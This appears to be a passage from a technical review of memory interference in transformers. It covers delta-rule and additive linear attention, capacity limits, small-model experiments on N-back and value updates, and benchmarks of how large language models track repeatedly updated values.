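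### Two ways to write to a fixed-size memory

Without the softmax, the order of multiplication in attention can change. The head no longer has to compare the query with every key, because it can combine keys and values in advance:

$$\sum_{j}(q\cdot k_j)\,v_j=q\,S,\qquad S=\sum_j k_j^{\top}v_j$$

The matrix *S* has *d*_k × *d*_v entries, where *d*_v is the length of a value vector. With both at 64, that is 4,096 numbers for a text of any length, while a cache for 1,000 tokens would hold 128,000. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, compare two rules for updating this matrix. The additive rule adds each new pair to what is already there:

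$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$$

The delta rule first reads out the value that the memory currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\eta_t\,k_t^{\top}\,(v_t-k_tS_{t-1})$$

The write strength *η*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is a number that the model computes from the current token.

To see the difference, let the values be plain numbers and the write strength 1. The key for blood pressure is (1, 0) and the key for heart rate is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap.

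| Written to memory | Additive rule: blood pressure | Additive rule: heart rate | Delta rule: blood pressure | Delta rule: heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 120 | 120 | – | 120 | – |
| Blood pressure 125 | 245 | – | 125 | – |
| Heart rate 70 | 287 | 217 | 122 | 70 |

In a real model the values are vectors, so 245 stands for the sum of the vectors for 120 and 125. Many versions of linear attention divide by the total match, which turns the sum into an average. Either way, the memory would be the same if 125 had come first, so no later computation can determine from the memory which reading is current.

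Under the delta rule, the second reading literally overwrites the first. The matrix after both writes is the same as if only 125 had been written, so no query can recover 120. At a write strength of 0.5, the old value would fade gradually, with half of it left after one update and 3% after five.

A softmax cache keeps both entries. If their keys are identical, a head gives each entry half the weight and returns the same even mixture as normalised linear attention. But another head whose keys contain information about order can still select either reading. Schlag and colleagues still consider an unchanging cache a drawback, because they think a memory should be able to revise what it holds.

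For the hospital record, a memory that follows the delta rule at full strength can return the current reading without proactive interference from earlier ones, but it can't return the initial reading. With the additive rule, proactive and retroactive interference are equally strong.

In the last row of the table, writing the heart rate also changed the stored blood pressure from 125 to 122, although nobody had taken a new reading. Only perpendicular keys avoid such crosstalk, and Schlag and colleagues point out that a key space of *d*_k dimensions can contain at most *d*_k mutually perpendicular keys.

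### How many associations fit

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, calculates how fast crosstalk builds up under the additive rule. Suppose *n* keys and values are independent random vectors of length 1. Querying the memory with key *m* returns

$$r_m=v_m+\sum_{j\neq m}(k_m\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

The average square of each dot product is 1/*d*_k, and since the values are independent, the cross terms average to zero. The expected squared error is therefore exactly (*n* − 1)/*d*_k. With 17 associations and *d*_k = 64, it is 0.25, so the error is about half as long as the correct value. With 65 associations, the error is as long as the correct value.

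Whether an error of that size matters depends on how the model uses the retrieved vector. If the task requires the value vector itself, capacity grows in proportion to *d*_k. If the task is only to identify which stored value is correct, most of the error is harmless because it is spread over all *d*_v dimensions. With 65 associations and *d*_v = 64, the correct value still scores about 1 against the retrieved vector, while wrong ones typically score within about 0.2 of zero. For this easier task, Qiao proves that capacity grows at least as fast as *d*_k² divided by a logarithm when *d*_v = *d*_k.

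He measured both capacities for *d*_k from 16 to 256 and fitted a power law to each. The exponent was 1.22 for faithful retrieval and 1.89 for identification, compared with predictions of 1 and nearly 2. Doubling *d*_k therefore multiplied the first capacity by about 2.3 and the second by 3.7. The first exponent probably exceeded 1 because the memories were small. Faithful capacity was about 2 associations at *d*_k = 16, or 38% of the theoretical limit for large memories, and 63 at *d*_k = 256, or 74% of the limit. It was still approaching the limit, so it grew faster than *d*_k.

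A language model choosing its next token is closer to identification, for which a fixed-size memory can hold considerably more associations. But both results assume unrelated keys, whose dot products are near 0. The keys for successive readings of one variable have dot products near 1, so retrieval adds each old reading to the result at almost full strength, and a larger matrix doesn't help. A fixed-size memory can therefore fail because it can't tell similar keys apart, long before it runs out of storage.

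The identification exponent was lower for the delta rule (1.48) and lower still for a rule that lets the whole matrix fade a little at every step (0.79). *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) nevertheless states that the delta rule has a better memory capacity than the additive rule at the same state size. The two claims are compatible because an exponent gives only the rate of growth, so a rule with a lower exponent may still hold more at a given size. Qiao's test also presented each key only once, so the delta rule's ability to correct earlier values gave no benefit.

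Dividing memory among heads has a different effect in linear attention from the one Adler found in softmax attention. Qiao varied the number and width of heads separately in small trained models. The total state size, *H d*²_head for *H* heads of width *d*_head, accounted for 98% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, and how the state was divided hardly mattered. If the total key dimension stays at 64, one head has a state of 4,096 numbers, while eight heads of width 8 have 512 in total. More heads at a fixed key dimension should therefore help softmax attention and harm linear attention. Adler cites GPT-2 training experiments by Zhong and colleagues (2025) that fit this prediction, in which merging heads improved a linear variant and made the standard one worse.

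### Blocking and overshadowing

An association can also be weak in a memory that has spare capacity. Qiao shows this by matching the rules for linear attention to theories of how animals learn to connect a cue, such as a tone, with an outcome, such as food. The additive rule corresponds to learning by co-occurrence alone. The delta rule is mathematically the same as the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in which an animal learns only to the extent that the outcome surprises it.

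One consequence is blocking. If an animal has already learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then appears together with the tone, it learns little about the light because the food is no longer a surprise. In a memory with the delta rule, *p* pairings of the first cue with the outcome leave a prediction error of (1 − *η*)^*p*, and the second cue can learn only from what is left. Compared with a control in which the first cue was irrelevant, its association is weaker by a fraction of

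$$1-(1-\eta)^p$$

With a write strength of 0.3 and eight pairings, this is 0.942. Suppose a hospital record mentions a penicillin allergy eight times next to "bed 4", and after that only next to "bed 4, Mr Lee". The earlier repetition would cause neglect, because a query with the name alone would retrieve the allergy at about 6% of the strength it would otherwise have. The additive rule produces no blocking.

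The formula assumes that the key for "bed 4, Mr Lee" is the sum of two perpendicular keys. When Qiao rescaled the combined key to length 1, the effect fell to 0.672. He also tested one- and two-layer models trained only on random cue-outcome pairs. In one-layer models, blocking was 0.084 with the delta rule and 0.002 with the additive rule. This measure reflects the direction of the output but not its strength, so it may understate the effect. A second test that avoids this problem gave 0.103 and 0.017, respectively. The rules still differed in the predicted direction after training, but the size of the blocking effect in a trained model remains unclear.

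Overshadowing occurs when two cues appear together from the start and the more prominent one gains most of the association with the outcome. In simulations where one cue was three times as strong as the other, the response to it was 3.04 times as large under the additive rule and 3.12 times as large under the delta rule. The effect comes almost entirely from the size of the keys, and the delta rule's error correction adds little.

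To test whether a memory can drop an association, Qiao used extinction, repeatedly presenting a learned cue with an empty outcome. In simulation, this removed 97% of the response under the delta rule and none under the additive rule. In trained one-layer models, it removed 96% and none, respectively. Animals often recover an extinguished response after a delay, which suggests that they suppressed the association without erasing it. Across 60 trained models, the largest average recovery was 0.29% of the original response, as would be expected if the association had been erased. Also consistent with erasure, relearning an extinguished association under the delta rule was hardly faster in the simulations than learning a new one.

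### Why the correspondence stops at softmax

Softmax attention has no matching theory in Qiao's comparison. Its competition occurs when a query reads the cache and depends on that query, whereas competition in the learning models occurs when a new association is written. In linear attention, a stored value contributes in proportion to the similarity between its key and the query, while in softmax attention its contribution grows exponentially with that similarity, at least until one item dominates.

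The trained softmax models also did not match the simple calculation. When a cue appears equally often with an outcome and with nothing, a head that averages over identical keys should lose half the response, but the trained models lost 99%. They had information about position, so they had probably learned to favour the later entries, although Qiao doesn't trace how.

In another test, he presented a set of pairs, gave every cue a new outcome, and asked for the current outcome. Softmax attention scored 1.000, where 1 is a perfect match, the delta rule scored 0.964, and the additive rule scored 0.854. Letting the old contents fade scored 0.855, so it did not help. The models were small and each cue changed only once, but softmax attention had no difficulty with the kind of update that the additive memory handled worst.

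### Several tasks in one prompt

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses interference between whole tasks. The prompt contains a series of regression problems. Each problem gives *M* examples of an input *x* and its answer *y* = *w*ₜ · *x*, followed by a new input. The hidden weights *w*ₜ change from one problem to the next. The model is a single layer of causally masked linear attention, with the parameters it would learn from prompts containing only one problem each.

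Such a layer adds up the products of inputs and answers over all the examples so far. With long training prompts and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 in *d* dimensions, its expected squared error on problem *t* is approximately

$$\frac{(d+1)M}{t^2(M+1)^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\lVert w_s\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s-w_t\Big\rVert^2$$

The first term comes from having a finite number of examples and shrinks as *M* grows. The second remains even with unlimited examples, because the layer applies the average of all the weights so far instead of the current weights. If the weights of different problems are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the second term averages *d*(1 − 1/*t*). A model that ignored the prompt and always answered 0 would have an error of *d*, so by the fifth problem the layer's error is at least four-fifths as large.

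Li and colleagues study forgetting by repeating a question from an earlier problem at the end of the prompt and measuring how much the prediction has changed. They attribute the change to a new weighting of the problems, not to lost information. They are right about the prompt, which still contains every example, but the sum inside the layer no longer shows which problem contributed what.

They also write that later problems cause more forgetting when they resemble the earlier one, but their formula implies the opposite. For two problems with many examples each, the expected squared change in the answer to the first is ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖²/4, which is zero if the problems are identical. Similar keys with different values cause the harm. The inputs here all come from the same distribution, and nothing in a question marks which problem it belongs to, so the layer cannot keep the two problems' examples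 apart.

The derivation applies only to linear attention, and the averaging it predicts doesn't follow from a shortage of attention. A layer trained on prompts with several problems might have learned to discount the earlier ones, and softmax attention could give them very little weight if their keys differed.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with softmax attention, on a prompt with sentiment classification examples followed by news classification examples. With 19 examples of each, accuracy on news was 68.4%, slightly above the 66.8% without the sentiment examples. Accuracy on sentiment at the end of the prompt fell from 92.2% to 53.6%, close to guessing between two labels. They say this confirms their theory, but a uniform average would have harmed both tasks, and the model favoured the later one. The accuracies don't show whether the model mixed the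 two sets of examples or kept answering as if every question were about news.

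## Controlled experiments on small transformers

Outsiders don't know which behaviors the training data of a language model such as Qwen encouraged. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch choose every training example. They can also record each attention weight during training, edit the finished model, and repeat the run from different random starting weights to see what changes. But the results may not transfer to large models, because a one-layer network trained on a vocabulary of 20 letters may fail for reasons that don't apply to a model with dozens of layers trained on ordinary text.

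### The N-back task

The N-back task is a standard test of human working memory. People see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the sequence t, r, t, the last letter is a match if N is 2 but not if N is 1. People get worse as N grows, and *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) reported a similar limit in ChatGPT. This was puzzling because a 24-letter sequence fits easily into the model's context. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed that self-attention limits transformers in the same way that, according to one psychological theory, scarce attention rather than scarce storage limits people.

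The experiments used transformers with one layer and one head, without the feedforward network or normalisation, so that the models had to rely on attention alone. Each sequence had 24 letters drawn from 20 consonants, with 8 matches. For each N, 50 models were trained on 800 sequences and tested on 200 others. Accuracy fell from N = 1 to N = 3 and kept falling roughly logarithmically up to N = 6. Over the first three values, N accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the models' accuracy rankings, so models trained on the same N also differed considerably. Most models with two layers or several heads scored above 95%, and their accuracy declined only slightly as N increased.

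At the start of training, each position spread its attention almost evenly over the letters before it. The weight then gathered on the letter N places back, and accuracy at a position rose along with it. To measure how far the weights remained spread out, Gong and Zhang added up the entropy of all 24 rows of attention weights:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

A row contributes 0 if all its attention weight is on one letter and ln *i* if the weight is spread evenly over *i* letters. The total was higher for larger N, where accuracy was lower, and they suggested that this spread of attention might cause the errors.

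The correlation is weak evidence that spreading attention lowers accuracy. Attention and accuracy both improve during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The total entropy also includes the first N rows, which have no letter N places back. At N = 6, those rows can add up to 6.6 (ln 6!) to the total, compared with 0 at N = 1, without affecting how well the model finds any target. Learning the task poorly may also cause a model to spread its attention. An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the spread directly and measuring whether accuracy changes.

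### Changing the spread

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) trained 300 new copies of the one-layer model, 50 for each N from 1 to 6. Each trained on fresh sequences at every step instead of a fixed set of 800, so a shortage of data can't explain their errors. Gong measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and grows as a model's responses to matches and non-matches differ more. d′ still fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6.

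If spread-out attention caused the errors, sharpening it in the trained models should have helped. Sharpening lowered d′ for every N from 1 to 5, by about 0.5 at N = 1, and raised it by at most 0.06 at N = 6. The models also had no general difficulty telling neighbouring places apart. Gong separated each attention score into a part that depends on the letters and a part that depends on distance, then compared the distance part for N places back with its value one place to either side. It was higher at N places back, by a margin of 4.5 at N = 1, 6.7 at N = 5 and 3.6 at N = 6. Even with a margin of 3.6, a letter one place off gets less than 3% of the weight it would get in the right place. Across the 300 models, this margin had almost no correlation with d′ (−0.05).

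The reason lies in what a single layer can compute. Suppose the head always puts fixed weights on the current letter *x* and the target letter *y*. The output is a weighted average, so any linear readout of it has the form *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). For two letters b and c, the scores of the matches bb and cc then add up to

$$f(b)+g(b)+f(c)+g(c)$$

The mismatches bc and cb add up to the same total as the matches bb and cc, so the readout can't give both matches a higher score than both mismatches. A head that always locates the target therefore couldn't solve this task. To detect a match, the model must shift its attention depending on whether the letters agree.

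Gong confirmed this by replacing the learned attention with a fixed mixture of the current and target positions, which brought d′ to within 0.07 of zero in all 720 one-layer models he tried, including variants of the original. The size of the change in attention on the target between matches and non-matches did predict performance, with a correlation of 0.62. At N = 1, every model attended more to the target when it matched, but at N = 6 only 18% did, and the rest attended less to it.

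The fixed total of attention weight may still play some part. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which removes the fixed total, raised d′ and flattened the decline, as did restricting attention to the highest-scoring positions. But scaling the scores with length, the usual remedy for dilution, did not flatten the decline. Competition for weight seems to hamper a one-layer model because it has to signal a match through the weights themselves.

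In a two-layer model, the first layer can copy the letter from N places back into the current position's residual stream, and the second can compare the two letters there. With learned position codes, two-layer models had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N, and d′ no longer declined as N grew. The limit that Gong and Zhang found was therefore mostly due to having too few layers. Two-layer models whose position code only favoured nearer letters, or that had no position code, stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 because their first layer could not single out the letter N places back.

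For comparison, Gong trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory of fixed size from letter to letter. The LSTM fell from 8.2 to 1.8 when its memory had 32 components but stayed at 7.9 or above when it had 512, as expected if storage were the limit. Another recurrent design barely declined even with 32 components, so memory size was not the only factor. Linear attention declined at both sizes.

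### Linear examples followed by quadratic ones

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, tested small transformers on prompts in which the task changes halfway. Their model had 12 layers with 8 heads each. A prompt contained pairs of an input *x*, made up of two random numbers, and an answer *y*. In a linear task, *y* is a weighted sum of the two numbers, and in a quadratic task, a weighted sum of their squares. The weights were new for every prompt, so the model had to infer them from the examples. No training prompt switched tasks.

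Each test prompt contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and then a quadratic question. Without any linear examples, the error was almost zero when the prompt contained more than two quadratic ones. Each additional linear example generally raised the error, and each additional quadratic example lowered it by less than the one before. When there were few quadratic examples, the first few linear examples caused most of the increase in error.

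A simple regression with unlimited access to every example would behave much the same. Suppose it fits a quadratic function to the whole prompt, unaware that the task has changed. The linear answers are uncorrelated with the squared inputs, so for large numbers of examples their only effect is to shrink the fitted weights towards zero. With *n*_L linear and *n*_Q quadratic examples, its squared error, as a fraction of the error from always answering 0, is

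$$\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_Q}\right)^2$$

When two quadratic examples follow ten linear ones, the fraction is 0.69. It falls to 0.25 with ten quadratic examples and 0.11 with twenty. The formula leaves out sampling noise, which matters with so few examples, but it reproduces the main pattern without assuming that attention is limited. Li and colleagues derived a similar average over tasks for linear attention. Rød and colleagues did not compare their models with this kind of regression, so it is uncertain how closely the models follow it.

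The models were trained on linear and quadratic tasks under three curricula. The sequential curriculum had linear tasks in the first half of training and quadratic tasks in the second. The mixed curriculum also began with linear tasks but then drew equally from both. The random curriculum drew equally from both throughout. After a switch to quadratic examples, the sequentially trained model recovered fastest and the randomly trained one recovered least, although both had spent half their training on quadratic tasks. The mixed model, which had spent only a quarter of its training on quadratic tasks, ranked between them.

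A limit set by the architecture doesn't predict such differences, because all three models had 12 layers and the same number of heads, and faced the same kinds of prompt. A discrimination limit could still differ between them if it depended on the keys each had learned, since one curriculum might produce more distinct keys than another, but training could then shift that limit.

The regression could also explain part of the ranking. If it allows for both linear and quadratic terms, it retains some of the earlier linear function and shrinks the quadratic one, and its squared error is twice as large as with quadratic terms alone. A model that had recently trained only on quadratic tasks might fit just the quadratic terms, while one that had always trained on both would have to allow for both. Consistent with this, when the team reversed the order of the examples, the sequential model did much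 worse on linear questions after quadratic examples, which the team attributes to catastrophic forgetting of the linear task. The regression doesn't explain why the mixed model recovered better than the random one, since both ended their training on the same mixture.

The team also tried models with 8 and 16 layers, and all three sizes had nearly the same average loss (0.054 or 0.055). That comparison used only linear tasks without a switch, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would have less interference. The error bars in the main experiment show variation among test prompts, not among repeated training runs, so some of the differences between curricula may be due to chance in training.

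### When the latest value is also the rarest

Liao and Liang (2026) show in *Shortcut Before Circuit* how much chance in training can matter. They trained transformers with 8 layers and 26.1 million parameters on artificial records much like the hospital example. Each record has 45 to 55 statements, each assigning a value to an attribute of some entity. One value appears several times before a later statement replaces it. A few unrelated statements follow, and then a query for the current value.

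The new value appears exactly once and the old one usually several times. "Take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" (with ties going to the later one) therefore give the same answer in every training record. A model can follow either rule, or some blend, and have the same training loss. Liao and Liang used five levels of repetition for the old value, from 3 to 16 copies, and five typical distances between the update and the question, from 2 to 16 statements. They trained three models for each of the 25 combinations, and all 75 had an accuracy of at least 0.999.

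To separate reliance on recency from reliance on rarity, the researchers edited the test records. If a record gives 120 five times and then 125 once, the edit keeps the first 120 and changes the other four to 125. The latest value is still 125, but the rarest is now 120. For each model, they measured the share of records in which the edit raised the odds of the old value relative to the new one. A share near 1 means that the model uses rarity as a sign that a value is current, and a share near 0 means that additional mentions make a value more likely. A model that relied only on recency would show no consistent shift.

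In 13 of the 25 combinations, the share differed by more than 0.3 among the three models. The gap was widest with 3 copies and a typical distance of 8, where the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Sampling error is at most about 0.025. In the model with a share of 0.098, the edit typically reduced the odds of the old value by only about 2%. In the model with a share of 0.977, it multiplied those odds by about 2.4 in records with fewer surviving copies and by 4.4 in records with more. Repetition therefore had almost no effect on the first model, while the third relied noticeably on rarity.

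These three models had the same architecture and were trained on records from the same generator, so a difference in capacity can't explain why they responded differently. Both rules satisfied the training objective equally well, and each run settled somewhere between them by chance. The rule can also change within a run. In one model, the share was 0.34 at step 10,000 and 0.86 at step 12,000, with an accuracy of 1.000 both times.

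Changing the capacity had no consistent effect on the results. Liao and Liang trained models with 4, 8 and 12 layers (13.4 to 38.7 million parameters) on one of the combinations with 3 copies. The shares, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.91, 0.13 and 0.12 with one set of starting weights and 0.26, 0.97 and 0.72 with another. The training data did affect the average tendency, which rose from 0.48 with 3 copies to 0.96 with 12, then fell to 0.88 with 16.

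These shares measure shifts in odds, which can be large without changing the answer, so the study doesn't show how often each model would return the old value in an edited record. It does show that equally accurate models of equal size can weigh the same conflict differently. Liao and Liang also had no comparison set trained on records in which recency and rarity disagreed, so they didn't directly test whether such records make the models converge on one rule.

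### Failing to learn retrieval

Before learning to look up the right entry, many of the models used a shortcut, copying the token at a fixed distance from the end of the record. Every statement has four tokens, so the answer's distance from the end depends only on how many statements follow the update. If that number is equally likely to be any of three values, the shortcut is correct a third of the time. In preliminary runs with only two copies of the old value, two models were still at 32.5% accuracy after 12,000 steps. The same architecture reached 100% with three copies and 16,000 steps of training, so low accuracy alone does not show that a model cannot handle the load. More repetition made the models abandon the shortcut sooner, after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps with 3 copies and about 400 with 12.

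In a side experiment, Liao and Liang tested the range of attention scores as a possible cause by reducing the initial scale of the scores to a quarter. The longest records have 224 tokens, so by the dilution formula a head needs a margin of 7.6 to put 90% of its attention on one token. At the reduced scale, a head can barely reach that margin, and only if its query aligns almost perfectly with one key and is nearly perpendicular to the rest. The models still learned retrieval within 1,000 steps with 16 copies, but neither of two models learned it in 16,000 steps with 3 copies.

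The range of available scores was no longer too narrow by the end of training, although the result looks like a shared-budget limit. The models can adjust their own scale, and the largest score available to one of the failed models had risen to 36.9, higher than in some models that had learned the task. The initial scale therefore affected whether a model learned the task, but the final range was wide enough to perform it. The reason is unknown because there were only two runs per condition and no record of how the scale changed during training.

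### How a learned rule can mimic a capacity limit

A model can also start failing at a specific load because of a rule it has learned. Suppose it scores each value by how often the record mentions it and adds a bonus worth five mentions to the latest value. If 125 appears once, at the end, the model answers 125 until the record contains seven mentions of 120, and then always answers 120. The scoring rule causes this sharp drop in accuracy, although a full memory could produce the same pattern. Training that produced a larger bonus would raise the threshold without any change to the heads.

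A model that follows the rule never fails when all the old readings are different numbers, however many there are, because each is mentioned only once. A head with a capacity limit, which can't separate similar keys, would still make errors in this case. Tests on large models can therefore distinguish the two explanations by varying the number of old readings separately from the number of times each one repeats.

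The small models can't replace such tests. None of their prompts was longer than a few hundred tokens, so the results are weak evidence about dilution in long documents, where the necessary margin is about twice as large. In ordinary text, recency and rarity often coincide but sometimes conflict, and large models may have trained on enough conflicting cases to learn one rule. Few researchers can train a large model several times to check this. If only one model prefers old values, the preference may be an accident of its training run, so a claim about transformers in general requires the same pattern in many independently trained models.

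## Behavioural tests: repeated updates in large language models

Wang and Sun ran PI-LLM, a test of repeated updates, on about 35 language models from nine developers to find out whether the models share a weakness. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The testing finished in May 2025, so the strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

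### The PI-LLM test

Each prompt names 46 variables, or keys, lists their updates and asks for the current value of every key in one answer. The keys are categories such as "landform", and their values are words from that category, so "landform: moraine" might later be replaced by "landform: dune". Each key receives between 3 and 400 updates, up to 18,400 in total, and the updates to different keys are mixed in random order. The model's score is the share of the 46 final values it gets right.

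Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 3 updates to 12 reduced it about as much as going from 100 to 400. Medium-sized models started at 100% and, with one exception, were at 0% by 400 updates. The group of largest models still had relatively high accuracy at that point, although Wang and Sun describe a universal decline towards zero.

A shared attention budget could produce a curve like this. Suppose the current value scores 4 higher than each old value of the same key, and the model's chance of a correct answer equals the current value's attention weight. Accuracy would then be 96% with 3 updates, 53% with 50 and 12% with 400, which is not far from a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But the values in a list are all different, so the current value would still have the largest weight, and the budget alone could cause these errors only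 if the models sampled their answers. They may have, since the example code in Wang and Sun's data release, *PI-LLM Bench*, sets no sampling temperature. However, later studies found the same kind of error with deterministic output, so sampling can't be the whole cause.

Wang and Sun also recorded which value a model gave when it was wrong. With few updates, the wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the current one. As updates accumulated, the errors spread to earlier values in the list. At the highest loads, many errors came from the earliest updates, and models increasingly returned words that had never been in the list. None of the three limits predicts this whole sequence. If a model's keys marked order only coarsely, a discrimination limit would make it confuse neighbouring updates, but a preference for the first updates looks more like position bias. Wang and Sun at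 first compared the last stage to a phase transition, in which a resource runs out, but in a later version of the paper they leave open whether the change is gradual.

### Updates in blocks

In a variant of the test, all the updates of one key came in a block before the next key began. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold, then dropped abruptly to near zero. The threshold differed between models, and within a model family it was higher for larger models. According to giantfish-fly, most models below 600 billion parameters failed after 50 to 100 updates per key, in prompts of no more than 25,000 tokens. Wang and Sun interpret the abrupt drop as a sign of a hard capacity limit.

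The new arrangement also moved the final values much further from the question. In random order, about 45 updates of other keys follow a key's last update on average, however long the list is. In blocks of 100 updates, the average is 2,250, and it grows with the load. Both arrangements also contain the same number of associations, so a memory that filled up should have failed at about the same load in both. Distance could explain the threshold, and so could a learned rule that gives the latest value a fixed bonus.

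### Model size and context length

To compare models, Wang and Sun computed the area under each accuracy curve and called it the Interference Endurance Score. Across 30 open models, size predicted the score (p = 0.005) but context window length did not (p = 0.886). Size and window length together explained 26% of the variance. The link with size was stronger among models with windows of about 128,000 tokens, where Wang and Sun report a squared correlation of 0.673 (p = 0.0016). With about 20 models, however, that p-value fits a correlation of 0.673, which would make the squared correlation only 0.45. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models of the same total size and often did worse.

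Larger models have more heads, more layers and a wider residual stream, and usually more training, so the effect of size doesn't show which of these helps. The result for context windows gives no sign that a model built to accept longer input is better at choosing among old values.

### Reporting more keys

In their fixed-length experiment, Wang and Sun gave all 46 keys either 125 or 350 updates and varied only how many of the keys a model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was right nearly 100% of the time when it had to report two keys and less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that the keys compete for a limited pool of resources.

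The fixed total of attention weight can't explain this by itself, because every head computes new weights for each token of the answer. Once the model has written "The current value of landform is", its heads can give all their weight to the landform entries, whatever else the model has to report. The earlier answers add competing text, but only several hundred tokens to the roughly 30,000 in the version with 125 updates.

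The drop in accuracy could arise while the model reads the updates. The prompt names the keys in advance, so a model that has to track only two could mark their entries as it reads. Marking 46 might exceed what the vector at one position can hold, which would be a storage limit. The drop could also arise while the model answers. Its earlier answers stay in the context, so an old value in one answer may lead it to copy more from the same part of the list. The scoring code also counts a missing or unreadable answer as wrong. An experiment could separate these two explanations by naming all 46 keys in advance and asking for the value of only one at the end. Accuracy should stay low if the problem is tracking and recover if it is answering.

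### Longer values

In another experiment, Wang and Sun made the values longer by joining several words into one string, with 20 updates per key. Accuracy fell below 40% for every model when values had ten words instead of one, and below 5% for nearly all models at forty words. Because the curves resemble those for more updates and more keys, they argue that value length, number of updates and number of keys all draw on a single resource.

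A longer string also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model copies each word correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will get ten words right 35% of the time and forty words 1.5% of the time. Words must also recur, because 20 values of 40 words need 800 words and each category has only 400. After a recurring word, the model may continue with the wrong string. Different causes can therefore produce similar curves. A better test of a single resource would change two loads together. If both loads use the same resource, reducing one should make up for an increase in the other. Wang and Sun changed one load at a time, except when they repeated the experiments on the number of keys at two update counts.

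### Instructions to forget

People can reduce interference by deliberately setting old information aside. Wang and Sun tried to get the same effect by inserting, late in the list, an instruction to forget all previous updates of a key. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini. The errors now clustered on the values just before the instruction. In another prompt, they asked models to first work out where the answer was in the text. Models correctly placed it at the end but retrieved it no more accurately than before.

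Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the updates worked better. In it, a user asks for all the current values and an assistant gives made-up answers. The remaining updates then follow in a new user message. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. The exchange added a boundary that the model could detect at later tokens, but it freed no space, because all the old values were still in the prompt. This suggests that at least part of the problem was selecting among intact entries. Accuracy still declined as updates were added, but the decline came later.

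Models that reason in writing before they answer did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons, and beyond about 100 updates they often reached their output limit. Newer models may be different, since Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini correctly answered all 36 prompts that contained 256 old values.

### Asking for the first value

All 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj tested did worse on the last value than on the first, so proactive interference (old information disrupting new) was stronger than retroactive interference (new information disrupting old). The effect size, which is the average gap between a model's two scores divided by the standard deviation of that gap across models, was 1.73. In comparable experiments with people, retroactive interference is usually stronger.

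The causal mask may explain the difference. When a model processes the first blood-pressure reading, there is no earlier one in the context, so the cached entry can record that this reading is the first, which stays true whatever follows. An entry cannot record that its reading is the last, because it is computed without access to later tokens. This explanation does not require limited attention capacity, but it is untested, as is the advantage for early tokens that Chattaraj and Raj suspect.

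They describe the errors as different in kind, with passive retrieval failures for the first value and active intrusions for the last, but the difference is one of degree. Of the errors on the first value, 46% were other values of the same key and 51% were retrieval failures, a category that includes refusals. For the last value, the shares were 56% and 43%. Fewer than 1% of errors in both cases were invented values, whereas Wang and Sun found that inventions became more common at high loads.

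Chattaraj and Raj also found opposite biases in where the wrong values come from. With three readings, the average position of the wrong value was 0.72 when the question was about the first reading and 0.12 when it was about the last, on a scale that appears to run from 0 for the first reading to 1 for the last. The task itself produces some of this contrast. A wrong answer about the first reading can only be the second or third, at 0.5 and 1, so random choice would average 0.75. For the last reading, random choice would average 0.25. Only the 0.12 therefore indicates a clear preference, for the first reading. This contradicts Wang and Sun, who found that errors at low loads came from just before the current value.

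### One capacity or two processes

Chattaraj and Raj found a weak correlation of 0.21 between models' scores for resisting retroactive and proactive interference. Two of their other results are also evidence against a single capacity, because changes that improve one score should then improve the other. Model size explained 49% of the variance in resistance to retroactive interference but only 6% for proactive interference. Six reasoning models scored 18% higher than the rest on retroactive interference but had the lowest scores of any group on proactive interference.

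These results depend heavily on which models are included. The scores in their appendix make it possible to recalculate the figures for smaller groups, with size on a logarithmic scale:

| Models | Correlation between the two scores | Retroactive variance explained by size | Proactive variance explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.21 | 49% | 6% |
| 33 without the reasoning models | 0.48 | 45% | 15% |
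| 13 with public weights | 0.55 | 47% | 35% |

The reasoning models may have failed for a separate reason, such as running out of room for output, as they did in Wang and Sun's tests. o1 and o4-mini have identical proactive scores, and so do o3 and o1-preview. Such ties could arise if both models in a pair stopped giving usable answers at the same load.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate it. They list GPT-5-nano at 2,500 billion parameters, the same as GPT-5. Among the 13 models whose size is public, size helps predict proactive resistance, as Wang and Sun found. But this depends on the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Without them, size explains 1% of the variance in proactive resistance and 27% in retroactive resistance, so neither pattern is reliable.

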